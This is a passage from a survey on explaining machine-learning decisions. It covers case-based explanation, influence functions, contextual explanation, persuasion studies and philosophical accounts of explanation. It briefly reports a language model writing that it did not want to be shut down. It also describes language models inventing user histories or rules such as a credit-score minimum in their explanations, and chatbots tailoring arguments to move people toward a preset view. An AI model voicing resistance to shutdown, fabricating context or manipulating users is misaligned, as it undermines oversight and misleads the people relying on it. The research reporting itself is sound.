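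In Horty's *reason model*, a precedent can settle more cases than in the result model because the judge also states which factors justified the decision. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a plaintiff who had taken security measures to protect a secret and whom the defendant had deceived. Two factors favoured the defendant, since the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. The judge decides for the plaintiff and gives the deception as the reason. Suppose a later case is the same except that the plaintiff took no security measures. The result model doesn't require a decision for this plaintiff, whose case is weaker. The reason model still does, because the judge has already ruled that deception alone outweighs the two factors favouring the defendant.

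Training data rarely include reasons, so researchers who apply these ideas to machine learning use the result model. They also have to deal with conflicting precedents. In an example from Di Florio and colleagues, one plaintiff wins and another loses with a stronger case. These precedents require a third plaintiff, whose case is stronger than the first but weaker than the second, to both win and lose. Common-law courts usually resolve such conflicts by following the more recent decision of the higher court, but the decisions in a table of past loans aren't ranked by authority in this way.

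### Reasoning from memory

Psychologists have long thought that people use earlier cases outside the law too. Eleanor Rosch's work in the 1970s suggested that people classify things by comparing them with a typical member of a category, or prototype. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer argued in 1978 that people compare a new thing with particular examples they remember.

In AI, Roger Schank argued in *Dynamic Memory* (1982) that people understand a new situation when it reminds them of an old one. This idea led to case-based reasoning, in which a program stores solved problems and adapts them. Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza divided the process into four steps in 1994, and Paulino-Passos and Toni (2023) still use them in their *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning*. Kristian Hammond's CHEF, a program from the 1980s that planned recipes, is a good illustration:

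1. **Retrieve:** asked for a stir-fry with beef and broccoli, CHEF finds a recipe for beef with green beans.
2. **Reuse:** it replaces the beans with broccoli.
3. **Revise:** a simulation shows that liquid from the beef would make the broccoli soggy, so CHEF changes the recipe to fry them separately.
4. **Retain:** it stores the new recipe for next time.

A program that answers by retrieving an earlier case can explain its answer by showing that case, and the explanation is faithful because the answer came from the case.

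People are often bad at recalling relevant earlier cases. In experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in the early 1980s, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Fewer than a third of participants used the story to find it, but about three-quarters did so after a hint that the story was relevant. An explanation that presents a similar case means people don't have to recall one themselves, but they may also need to be told what the two cases have in common.

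### The nearest training cases

Most machine learning models do not look up earlier cases when they produce an output. Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999) suggested in *Case-Based Explanation of Non-Case-Based Learning Methods* that researchers could still find the training cases such a model treats as most similar to a new one. For a neural network, they can run every training example through the network, record the internal activity each one produces, and pick the examples whose activity is closest to what the new input produces.

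The loan example shows why the choice of similarity measure matters. The table compares our applicant (40, 15, 3) with three earlier applicants in three ways: by their raw figures, by how many points each figure contributes to the score, and by the score itself. The first two measures add up the differences over the three features.

| Earlier applicant (income, debt, years) | Outcome | Raw figures | Contributions | Score |
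|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 15, 6 | Approved | **3** | 6 | 6 |
| 46, 15, 3 | Officer | 6 | **3** | 3 |
| 56, 25, 3 | Officer | 26 | 16 | **0** |

Each measure picks a different person. The applicant would probably say the first is most like her, but that person got a loan and she did not. The third has exactly her score, so the model treats them the same, but he earns and owes much more than she does, so she may not see the resemblance. As a measure gets closer to what the model computes, the case it picks may mean less to her.

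Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane's "twin systems" take the middle course. In a 2019 paper, they paired a neural network, which makes the prediction, with a simple program that finds the nearest cases in the same training data to use as examples. One of their methods calculates how much each feature contributed to the network's output for each case, then finds cases with similar contributions, as in the table's fourth column. The examples therefore reflect which features influenced the network's output, but the network doesn't look them up when it makes its prediction.

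### Prototype networks

Another approach builds the comparison into the network. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) presents ProtoPNet, an image classifier whose prototypes are small patches of training images. The network divides a new image into patches and measures how similar each one is to each prototype. It keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, called its activation, and computes a weighted sum of the activations for every class. The explanation shows the user the prototypes with the highest activations.

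*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows how explaining a decision by earlier cases can mislead, using an invented network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. The paper names the prototypes only to help the reader.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Activation, image 1 | Activation, image 2 |
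|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For image 1, the scores are:

emperor = 10 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 47

royal = 5 × 1 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 115

For image 1, the network outputs "royal penguin", and the explanation is that the bird has a royal penguin's beak. For image 2, the royal score is still 115, but the emperor score is 60 + 70 + 7 = 137, so the network outputs "emperor penguin". The royal beak still has the highest activation, so an explanation that shows only the top prototype is the same for both images, although the network puts them in different classes.

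The explanation leaves out the weaker prototypes, which together decided the second case. Soria and colleagues therefore keep adding prototypes until the explanation guarantees the output. For image 1, the royal beak is not enough, because the other activations could be anything up to 8. Adding the next highest activation, 3 for the neck patch, limits the rest to at most 3. The worst case for "royal" is then an activation of 3 for the emperor beak and for the back and belly, and 0 for the crests. The royal score would still be 95 and the emperor score 81, so two prototypes are enough to guarantee "royal penguin".

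Real networks need many more prototypes. ProtoPNet explanations usually show ten, but Soria and colleagues found that ten were generally too few on six of the seven image collections they tested. A guarantee took an average of 25 prototypes for car models and 239 for bird species. Wrong outputs needed longer explanations than correct ones (141 prototypes against 12 for the cars), so a long explanation may help flag an error. A second method, which uses the distances between image patches and prototypes, gave shorter explanations on some collections of small images but needed thousands of comparisons for the birds. The researchers accept that people can't use explanations this long, and take this as evidence that prototype networks are less interpretable than their designers claimed.

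A prototype network computes its output from similarities to its prototypes, but these may not be similarities that a person would recognise. In *This Looks Like That... Does It?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) added invisible noise to images of birds and made a prototype of a bird's head match another bird's stomach.

### Which examples changed the model?

A training example can affect an output without resembling the input, because it helped set the model's weights. To measure this effect, one could remove the example, train the model again and see what changes. This is impractical for a large model with millions of examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics that estimates the result without retraining:

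change in weights ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × g

Here n is the number of training examples. The gradient g measures how much small changes in the weights affect the model's error on the removed example, and so how strongly that example was pulling on the weights. H measures how quickly the average error over all the training data rises as the weights move away from their current values. If it rises steeply, the other examples hold the weights in place, and removing one has little effect. Once researchers know how the weights would change, they can estimate the change in any output.

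The simplest case is a model with one weight, which always predicts the average of its training examples. Suppose a lender has lost 10, 12, 14, 16 and 28 thousand on five bad loans, so the model predicts a loss of 16. If the error is half the squared difference, H is 1 and g for the largest loss is 16 − 28 = −12. The formula estimates that removing this loan would change the prediction by −12/5 = −2.4. The average of the other four losses is 13, so the actual change is −3. The estimate gets more accurate as the number of examples grows.

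Koh and Liang also compared two classifiers that distinguished pictures of dogs and fish. For a simple classifier, the training examples that helped most in classifying a picture of a fish were similar pictures of fish. For a neural network, one of the five most helpful examples was a picture of a dog. An explanation that showed only the nearest cases would have left out the dog picture.

These estimates can be poor for neural networks. The method assumes that training has found the single best set of weights, which is rarely true of a deep network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) found in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that the accuracy of the estimates varied with the network's depth and width and with how it was trained. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) showed that for neural networks the method estimates what would happen if the network stayed close to its present outputs,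 which is somewhat different from what would happen if it were retrained.

Removing one example is also a but-for test, and it has the same weakness as the courts' version. If the training data include ten nearly identical loans, removing any one of them may not change the output, just as the house would still have burned down if only one of the two fires had occurred. Each loan then appears to have no influence, although the ten together determined the output.

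### Tracing what a language model writes

Training examples are especially interesting for language models, because people want to know whether a model copied an answer, pieced it together or worked it out. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. The most influential passages often only shared words with the output in small models, but tended to share its subject in the largest ones. For example, when a model wrote that it did not want to be shut down, the influential passages were about survival and about machines with human emotions. The influence was usually spread over so many passages that a short list of sources would have left most of it out.

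The contents of a useful list may also depend on the task. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) found that documents influencing the answer to a factual question often contained the answer. Documents influencing the answer to a mathematical question rarely did, but many showed how to solve the same kind of problem, in formulas or code.

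A source can support an answer without having influenced it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared influence estimates with a keyword search, using a model with 8 billion weights and more than 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. The keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact, which someone checking the answer would want. The influence method was better at finding passages that affected the output, which someone studying the model would want.

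OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches trillions of tokens of training text for word-for-word matches with a model's output and displays them within seconds. It does not estimate influence, and its developers warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the output or as evidence that it is correct. The tool also needs the complete training data, which most companies keep secret.

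### Training data as precedents

In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma again draw on law, treating the training examples as precedents and the model's output as a decision to defend. Their method needs no access to the model's inner workings. It cites a training case with the same outcome and minimal relevant differences, meaning that no other such case has only some of those differences. An imaginary opponent can then point out the differences or cite cases with the opposite outcome. The explanation is the series of replies that defeats every objection.

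In their example, a model has decided for a plaintiff who protected a secret but disclosed it to outsiders. The defendant bribed an employee, and the product could be copied by taking it apart. The method might cite an earlier case that the plaintiff won after the defendant deceived him. The opponent could object that there was no deception this time and that the earlier product could not be copied this way. A possible reply is that bribery is just as dishonest as deception and matters more than how easy the product is to copy. The method would need knowledge that is not in the training data to give that reply. Without it, the method can only show what someone would have to assume for the precedent to support the decision.

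Prakken and Ratsma tested the method on data about mushrooms, telephone customers and university admissions. On average, each case had between 77 and 106 equally good precedents, so the choice of one was rather arbitrary. In more than 90% of cases, the opponent could not point to any relevant difference from the cited precedent, so most of the available types of argument were not used. The opponent failed to find a difference more often when a real classifier's prediction was correct than when it was wrong. The rates were 95% and 69% for university admissions, but 97% and 94% for telephone customers. A prediction that is hard to defend may therefore be worth checking, at least on some kinds of data. Prakken and Ratsma did not test the explanations on users.

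The method works best if the data are consistent, meaning that no case has the opposite outcome to the one the other cases force. Van Woerkom and colleagues checked this for 5,873 people in the COMPAS data, which record whether people reoffended within two years of an arrest. Only 8% of the cases were consistent. A few unusual cases caused much of the inconsistency. In one, a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences did not reoffend. Under the result model, his case forces the prediction "will not reoffend" for 4,036 people who seemed to be at no greater risk, but 1,765 of them did reoffend.

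The researchers point out that reoffending does not follow precedent. If a woman of 49 with no earlier offences commits another crime, nobody else has to do the same. But an official who rates one person as high-risk should give the same rating to someone who seems more dangerous. When the researchers kept only age and number of earlier offences, and replaced the real outcomes with ratings from a simple risk rule, the data became fully consistent.

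The same distinction applies to loans. A lender can treat its past decisions about applicants as precedents, but records of who repaid are facts about what borrowers later did. If one borrower repaid despite heavy debts, the lender is not obliged to approve everyone who owes less.

### A model need not have used the case it shows

The main difficulty with case-based explanation is that a court has to follow a binding precedent, whereas a model may never have used the case cited to explain its output. Prakken and Ratsma say their method shows how a different, more interpretable model could justify the prediction, which may have nothing to do with how the original model made it. Twin systems are open to the same objection, although they stay closer to the network. Influence functions do address what shaped the model, but only approximately, and the examples they find may not look relevant to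 anyone.

Judges, too, sometimes make up their minds first and look for precedents afterwards. The citation still matters, because the losing side can argue that the precedent does not apply, and a higher court can reverse the decision if they are right. The precedent therefore limits what a judge may decide, even if it did not persuade her. A case found to explain an opaque model's decision sets no such limit unless somebody commits to following it. The lender could promise, for example, never to refuse anyone who is at least as strong on every count as an applicant it has approved. Its formula already satisfies this rule, because extra income or years always raise the score and extra debt always lowers it. A neural network might break the rule, and a rejected applicant could prove it with a single earlier case. Precedents used this way are better suited to contesting a decision than to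 revealing how the model reached it.

One reply is to use models that actually decide by similarity. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, the oldest kind, find the most similar training cases and output the most common class among them, so showing these cases is a completely faithful explanation. Paulino-Passos and Toni tested a method that starts from a default outcome and uses earlier cases as arguments against each other until one outcome remains. It predicted reoffending correctly 66.3% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests. The two were also nearly equal on simulated decisions about welfare benefits.

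Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, apply the same kind of argument to credit card applications. In one example, a bank has refused an applicant with a short credit history and approved another who had a short history and too little income but had long been in steady work. A new applicant has a short history and a good relationship with the bank. If the bank assumes approval by default, the earlier refusal counts against her. The earlier approval would cancel out that refusal, but it doesn't apply to her because she lacks some of the approved applicant's features, so the bank refuses her. This explanation describes exactly how the method reached its decision. It also reveals a flaw, since her good relationship with the bank made no difference.

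To make the method work on cases written in ordinary language, the researchers had a language model read each earlier case and pick out the relevant factors. This approach predicted the method's outcomes better than giving a language model all the cases in one prompt, but only when the new case had many factors. People can still inspect the argument between cases, but the factors it uses come from an opaque model.

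Pedro Domingos proved in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) that the output of a neural network trained by gradient descent is approximately a sum over all its training examples, each weighted by its similarity to the new input. This suggests that every such network decides by similarity in some sense. But the similarity depends on the whole course of training, the weights change with each new input, and the sum includes every example. The result therefore doesn't justify explaining a decision by showing a user a few training examples.

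### What examples do for people

Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, tested examples on 1,150 users of a drawing game in which a neural network guesses what someone has drawn. When the network failed to recognise a drawing, some users saw typical drawings of what they had been trying to draw. Others saw the drawings that the network rated most similar to theirs, which could be of something else. People who saw typical drawings felt they understood the network better and thought it more capable. The similar drawings did not reliably have this effect, perhaps because they exposed the network's limitations. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, warn that such comparisons can confuse users. But the similar drawings were arguably more informative, because they showed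 what the network had mistaken the user's drawing for. The study measured only people's impressions, and a lower opinion of the network after a mistake may be accurate.

Examples can also make mistakes seem more acceptable. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) showed 349 people a network's classifications of handwritten digits, with or without similar training examples from a twin system. People who saw the examples judged the network's errors to be more correct. If a badly written 4 appears next to training images of 9s that look just like it, the mistake is easier to understand. The examples help explain why the network failed, but they could hinder someone whose job is to catch its errors.

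The most similar case is not always the most convincing. In *Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues (2004) argued for choosing a case between the new one and the decision boundary, and found that people generally preferred such cases to the nearest ones. Suppose the lender approves someone with an income of 50, a debt of 12 and 5 years in the job. An earlier approval at 51, 12 and 5 is very similar, but the extra thousand of income may have made the difference. The approval at 45, 15 and 5 is less similar but more persuasive, because that applicant was weaker and still got the loan. Horty's result model uses this *a fortiori* reasoning.

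## What must an explanation take from the situation and the listener?

A listener's existing beliefs affect which earlier case will persuade her, and much the same is true of other kinds of explanation. Researchers use "contextual" in two senses. Chari and colleagues apply it in their catalogue to explanations that mention something beyond the system's explicit inputs and output, such as the user, the setting or the wider situation. Philosophers with a pragmatic view of explanation make the more basic claim that context determines what counts as an answer.

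Suppose the lender says it sent our applicant's case to an officer because the main employer in her town is about to close. That explanation is contextual in the catalogue's sense. If the lender instead tells the applicant about her debt and an auditor about its lending policy, because they want to know different things, it takes account of context in the pragmatic sense.

### One question with several right answers

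Bas van Fraassen gives the example of a father who asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. If the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb, he is being cheeky, because his father wanted to hear that they are expecting visitors. But if they are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, the answer about the switch is right and the one about visitors is useless. The contrast is the same in both cases (the light is on rather than off), so something else about the question must have changed.

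In van Fraassen's theory, a why-question has a *topic* (the fact the questioner asks about), a contrast class and a *relevance relation* (the kind of reason the questioner wants). *Explanation from Specification* (Naik and Turán, 2020) calls these P, X and R. "Because A" can answer the question only if A stands in the relation R to P and X together. Depending on R, A may be a cause, a justification, a purpose, a motive or a function.

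Three people might ask why the applicant's case went to an officer rather than straight to approval. Suppose the lender set its approval line at 20 because too many past borrowers below it had missed payments.

| Who asks | Kind of reason wanted | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Something she can change | With 7.5 thousand less debt, she would have got the loan. |
| The loan officer | Something that still needs judgement | Her debt pulled her score down to 14, and the formula ignores what she borrowed the money for. |
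| An auditor | A justification | The lender approves nobody below 20 automatically, because too many such borrowers missed payments. |

All three answers are true, but each would leave the other two people unsatisfied. The auditor wants to know why the lender put the approval line where it is. The model's formula and cut-offs show where the line is but don't include the lender's reasons, so even a completely faithful explanation of the model would not answer the auditor's question.

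### Can anything count as relevant?

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen put no limits on the relevance relation. Someone could ask why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another date, and want an answer in terms of the influence of the stars. On van Fraassen's account, a true description of the sky at Kennedy's birth would then answer the question, although it doesn't explain his death. They argued that for any two truths, some relevance relation lets one explain the other.

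Van Fraassen had a partial reply. In his theory, a question arises only against background knowledge, and someone who accepts modern science should reject the question about the stars instead of answering it. Kitcher and Salmon argue that any such restriction brings back the old problem of saying which facts are objectively relevant to which, and that pragmatics alone cannot solve it.

Naik and Turán treat the openness of the theory as an opportunity. They want users to specify the kind of reason they need, and computer scientists to design a method that supplies it. A chemist might ask which part of a molecule led a neural network to its classification, while a forensic expert might want arguments for and against a conclusion. In either case, the explanation has to be accurate about the model, at least near the input in question.

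In machine learning, it seems right to let the listener's interests determine what kind of answer she needs, and then to check whether an answer of that kind is true by testing the model. An applicant who believes in astrology can ask what her date of birth had to do with the decision, but the lender can show that changing it leaves her score at 14.

### What listeners read into an explanation

An explainer who knows what kind of reason the listener wants must still decide how much to say. Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in a conversation expect each other to follow four maxims:

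- **Quantity:** give as much information as the listener needs, and no more.
- **Quality:** don't say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

Because listeners expect this, they also draw conclusions from what a speaker omits. In Grice's example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy, and mentions only the student's good English and regular attendance. Readers conclude that the student is bad at philosophy. Similarly, an applicant who hears only about her debt may conclude that her income played no part, although another 12 thousand of income would also have got her approved.

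Denis Hilton built on Grice in 1990 by modeling explanation as conversation. In his model, a true cause makes a poor explanation if the listener already knows it. Ben Slugoski and colleagues tested this in 1993 by asking people to explain a boy's crime to someone who knew about either his personality or his circumstances. Participants tended to mention whichever the listener didn't know about. By this standard, the lender should tell the applicant that scores from 12 to just under 20 go to an officer, but it needn't tell the officer, who sees such cases every day.

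The philosopher Douglas Walton distinguished explaining from arguing. When someone asks for an explanation, both sides accept that the event happened, and she wants to understand it. When she challenges a claim, she doubts it and wants evidence. A conversation can move from explanation to challenge without warning. If the applicant replies that she owes only 7.5 thousand, she is disputing the figure, so the lender should check its records rather than explain the formula again. Walton also thought that an explainer should question the listener to check that she has understood, rather than take her word for it.

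Most explanations of AI systems come without any such exchange, and people can draw wrong conclusions from them. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a neural network's decision on a credit limit. Each participant saw SHAP shares, a counterfactual, and curves that showed how the score would change as one feature varied. They generally understood what each explanation stated, but seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual had mattered most to the original score, and four thought that a feature's SHAP share showed which way to change it.

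Neither conclusion follows. Our applicant's share for debt was −4 because she owed more than average. If she took the minus sign as advice to increase her debt, she would lower her score further. The mistake about counterfactuals is easy to understand in Grice's terms, since a cooperative speaker would normally mention what matters most.

Showing people all three explanations together did not reliably correct their mistakes, and neither did a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. Xuan and colleagues designed a chatbot that first tells users when the current explanation can't answer their question, and why, before offering one that can. In an online study with 316 participants, this chatbot significantly helped people recognise conclusions that an explanation did not support.

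### Facts from outside the model

The catalogue's sense of "contextual" draws heavily on context-aware computing, which develops systems that adapt to conditions such as a user's location or activity. Anind Dey's widely used definition of context covers any information that describes the situation of a relevant person, place or object. A phone that silences itself during meetings, for example, might use its owner's calendar, her location and the noise in the room. She can't see which of these it used, so she may not know why it didn't ring.

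Brian Lim and Dey listed questions that users of such systems ask, and Chari and colleagues compare these questions with their own explanation types. Users want to know what the system's inputs and outputs are, how certain it is, why it did something, why it didn't do something else, what it would do if things were different, and when it behaves in a certain way.

The phone did use its location, so an explanation that mentions the location can be faithful. The catalogue's definition covers only context that "affected the computation", but Chari and colleagues left this condition out when they wrote the definition in formal logic for their *Explanation Ontology*. In the formal version, a contextual explanation must draw on a system's recommendation and on contextual knowledge about either the situation or the record of the case, such as a patient's file, but the system need not have used that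 knowledge.

The looser definition fits what clinicians ask for. In a study of how they would use a diabetes-care prototype, clinicians needed everyday or contextual explanations more than half the time.

#### Adding medical guidelines to a risk score

*Leveraging Clinical Context for User-Centered Explainability* (Chari, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) presents a first version of a system that adds medical context to predictions. *Informing clinical assessment by contextualizing post-hoc explanations of risk prediction models* (Chari, Acharya and colleagues, 2023) extends the system and tests it with doctors. A neural network estimates the risk that someone with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes will develop chronic kidney disease within a year, using only the patient's diagnoses, age group and sex.

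SHAP assigns each of these features a share of the predicted risk. Language models then search the American Diabetes Association's guidelines for passages relevant to the patient, the prediction or the features SHAP identified. For instance, if high blood pressure contributed to the risk, the system can quote the guidelines' advice on setting blood pressure targets.

The search often failed on the 71 questions about diseases, where even the best model's top answer was relevant slightly less than half the time. The models did much better on the six questions about drugs. They were BERT and its relatives, which are small and old by today's standards, so a current model would probably find better passages.

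Four clinicians then thought aloud while using a dashboard to review three patients each from a set of 20 typical high-risk patients. All four saw value in connecting the predicted risk to the patient's other conditions and to the guidelines. They particularly welcomed context when a feature on SHAP's list was puzzling, as when one asked how a skull fracture could raise the risk of kidney disease. They also wanted to know which risk factors the patient could change, how the patient's blood sugar had varied over time, and whether any of the patient's drugs might harm the kidneys. The system's sources could address six of the twelve needs the researchers identified. The study is good evidence of what clinicians ask for, but with so few participants and no comparison group, it is not good evidence of whether context improves their decisions.

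The main problem is that the network never used most of this context, and a better search would not change that. The system may report that a patient's blood sugar is very high and quote the guidelines on insulin, even though the network had no laboratory results. The advice may be medically sound but not explain the prediction. A clinician who wrongly assumes that the prediction accounts for blood sugar will leave the predicted risk as it is, when they might otherwise have adjusted it upwards.

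The loan officer is in the same position. If the applicant's employer is about to close, he needs to know that the formula ignored this, so that he can allow for it himself. Telling him "Her employer is closing, and her score does not reflect that" would be true and more useful than the false explanation that the system referred her because her employer is closing. In their 2021 paper, Chari and colleagues list whether each answer came from the algorithms or from the guidelines. Labeling every statement this way would prevent much of the confusion.

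#### Context that nobody supplied

Language models make the problem worse because they can invent context. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that explained film recommendations. When its prompt contained nothing about the user's tastes, it made up a history or favourite genre for her.

Such inventions can be hard to spot. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025) illustrates the strengths of explanations by language models with an imaginary conversation about a refused loan. The system starts from SHAP shares for credit score, income, debt and employment, and tells the applicant that his credit score of 580 is below the usual minimum for approval, although the SHAP shares include no minimum. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) points out that faithfulness can fail twice in this arrangement, because the explanation method may misrepresent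 the model and the language model may then misrepresent the method's result.

### Guessing what the listener knows

Hilton's advice to leave out what the listener already knows assumes that the explainer can tell what that is. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025), in *ELI-Why*, asked GPT-4 to answer questions such as "Why is the sky blue?" for people with an elementary, high-school or graduate education. Raters who didn't know the intended level identified it about half the time, compared with a third by chance. For explanations the researchers had collected from websites, the figure was 79%. Raters judged most of GPT-4's answers to be at high-school level, whatever level the researchers had asked for.

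That experiment used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and simple prompts, so it is weak evidence about current models. But *Mind the Prompt* (2026) reports similar figures for explanations of automated plans. Five computer scientists correctly identified the intended reader 49.8% of the time for construction plans and 62.4% for agricultural plans.

Systems seem to explain better when they have evidence about the particular listener. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) compared four ways of ordering the information in explanations of recommendations. People answered 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly when the order followed a profile drawn from their own history, and 73.0% when it followed a profile generated by a language model. With the other two orders, they answered 64% to 66% correctly. A system without such a history could use other clues. For example, *ExPerT* (2026) presents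 a system that infers users' expertise from their wording and how they type.

Research on teaching gives mixed results on whether tailoring material to the student helps them learn. In *Learning in Context* (2025), students who studied personalised material scored higher on a test than those who studied the standard version. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) found no evidence that students learned more when a tutoring system added an explanation of their own error to a general explanation. The extra explanation may have been redundant, or may have given them more to read.

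Personal details can also affect explanations unintentionally. A language model needs an applicant's actual figures to write a coherent account of her SHAP shares, but *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) warns that these figures often act as proxies for legally protected characteristics. Two applicants with the same score could therefore get different explanations because their figures suggest different protected characteristics.

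### Informing or persuading

Tailoring an explanation to a listener can change her mind without giving her new evidence. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three drug-company stocks, discussed them with a chatbot and ranked them again. The stocks were about equally good, and the chatbot argued for a ranking the researchers assigned in advance. For half the participants, it adapted the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their circumstances and values but kept the evidence and recommendation the same.

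This raised the share of people who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and roughly doubled the odds of a bigger move towards the chatbot's ranking. Participants said they felt more influenced, but did not rate the chatbot as more correct or trustworthy. A lender that asked customers only how much they trusted its explanations could therefore miss the effect. Adapting the chatbot's manner to the participant's personality did not reliably change rankings.

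Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) found in *Personalized to Persuade* that a chatbot was less persuasive than a plain version when it tailored its explanations with analogies from the listener's work, studies or hobbies. They asked 407 people to decide on a budget for a flood barrier in a fictional city. Participants read the experts' recommendation, then talked to a chatbot that argued against it. Adding a warm tone to the analogies made the chatbot about as persuasive as the plain version. In every version, most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

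The results may differ because the two experiments tailored their advice in different ways. An argument that appeals to someone's values gives her a reason to care about the conclusion, whereas an analogy from her hobby may just seem contrived. The experiments also used different tasks, and both tested advice rather than explanations of a model's output.

An explanation can make people rely on a model more even if nobody has tailored it. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict incomes or students' results with help from GPT-4o. Those who saw a neutrally worded explanation followed the model's predictions more often than those who saw only the predictions, but they were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because they also followed more of the wrong predictions.

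As a safeguard, the lender could vary the selection and wording for each listener but take every statement from the same record of the decision. If it told the applicant that her debt had counted against her and told the auditor that debt had not affected the decision, anyone who compared the two explanations would notice the contradiction. But using the same record would not stop a lender from choosing only the true statements that suit it, as Bob did when he told Alice about her income and work but not her gender.

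## What would a scientific explanation of a neural network be?

A lender that scores applicants with a three-term formula can write out the whole calculation behind a decision on one line, but for a neural network that calculation can run to billions of numbers. Developers who repeat it exactly may still not understand why the network gave its output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls research on this problem a "strange science" because researchers use experiments to study a mathematical object whose formula they already have.

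Philosophers of science disagree about what an explanation adds to a complete record, and their main accounts set very different standards for explaining a neural network. These accounts apply to explanations of the model itself. An AI system can also cite science about the world, such as the biology behind a treatment, which raises a separate problem.

### Deducing the output from laws

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that explaining an event means deducing it from facts about the case and at least one general law. For example, a balloon grew because someone heated the gas in it at constant pressure, and all gases expand under those conditions. The law must not be true by accident. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) repeats the example of a school board whose members all happen to be bald. Anyone who knew this could deduce that a particular member is bald,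 but the deduction would not explain why he is bald.

The best-known objection grew out of work by the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. If a flagpole is 10 metres tall and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, it follows from the laws of optics that the pole's shadow is 10 metres long. This deduction explains the length of the shadow. Someone who knows the length of the shadow and the angle of the sun can also deduce that the pole is 10 metres tall. Both deductions meet Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, but the length of the shadow doesn't explain the height of the pole.

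The loan model has the same problem. An auditor who knows that our applicant scored 14, with an income of 40 and 3 years in her job, can work out her debt:

debt = (0.5 × 40 + 2 × 3 − 14) / 0.8 = 15

Nobody would say that she owes 15 thousand because she scored 14.

For a neural network, the account is either too easy or too hard to satisfy. Every output follows from the weights and the input by arithmetic, so if the weights count as a law, every output has an explanation that fully satisfies the account but that nobody understands. If the weights don't count, because they describe only one network, researchers need laws about networks in general. They have found some regularities, such as the smooth fall in a language model's average error as the model and its training data grow, but a law about average error doesn't explain why a network rejected a particular applicant.

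### Tracing the causes

Wesley Salmon argued that an explanation must trace the causal processes that led to an event. In his view, a causal process can carry a mark from one place to another. If someone scratches a moving car, the scratch travels with the car. If the car's shadow bends as it crosses a post, it regains its shape once past the post, so the shadow is not a causal process. This account implies that the flagpole helps explain its shadow and not the reverse, because sunlight travels past the pole to the ground, while nothing travels from the shadow to the pole.

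However, the account includes irrelevant details. In an example by Christopher Hitchcock, a player hits a billiard ball with a chalked cue, which gives the ball both momentum and a smear of blue chalk, but only the momentum explains why the ball goes into the pocket. Absences are also a problem, because a plant can die from not being watered even though no process connects the missing water to the plant.

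A developer can easily satisfy Salmon's account of explanation by recording a network's whole calculation. But many of the intermediate results may have made no difference to the output, and the recording doesn't show which ones did. To find out, the developer has to change them and see what happens to the output, as Hitchcock and Woodward's account requires.

### Explaining more with less

Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of separate facts we have to accept. The kinetic theory, for example, accounts for several laws about gases by treating a gas as a collection of moving molecules. Philip Kitcher developed a related view that the best explanations derive the most conclusions using the fewest patterns of argument.

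Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this idea into a measure for explanations of networks. They compare the probability that an explanation gives to several observations together with the probabilities it gives to each one separately. For two observations, the measure is:

log₂ [P(both) / (P(first) × P(second))]

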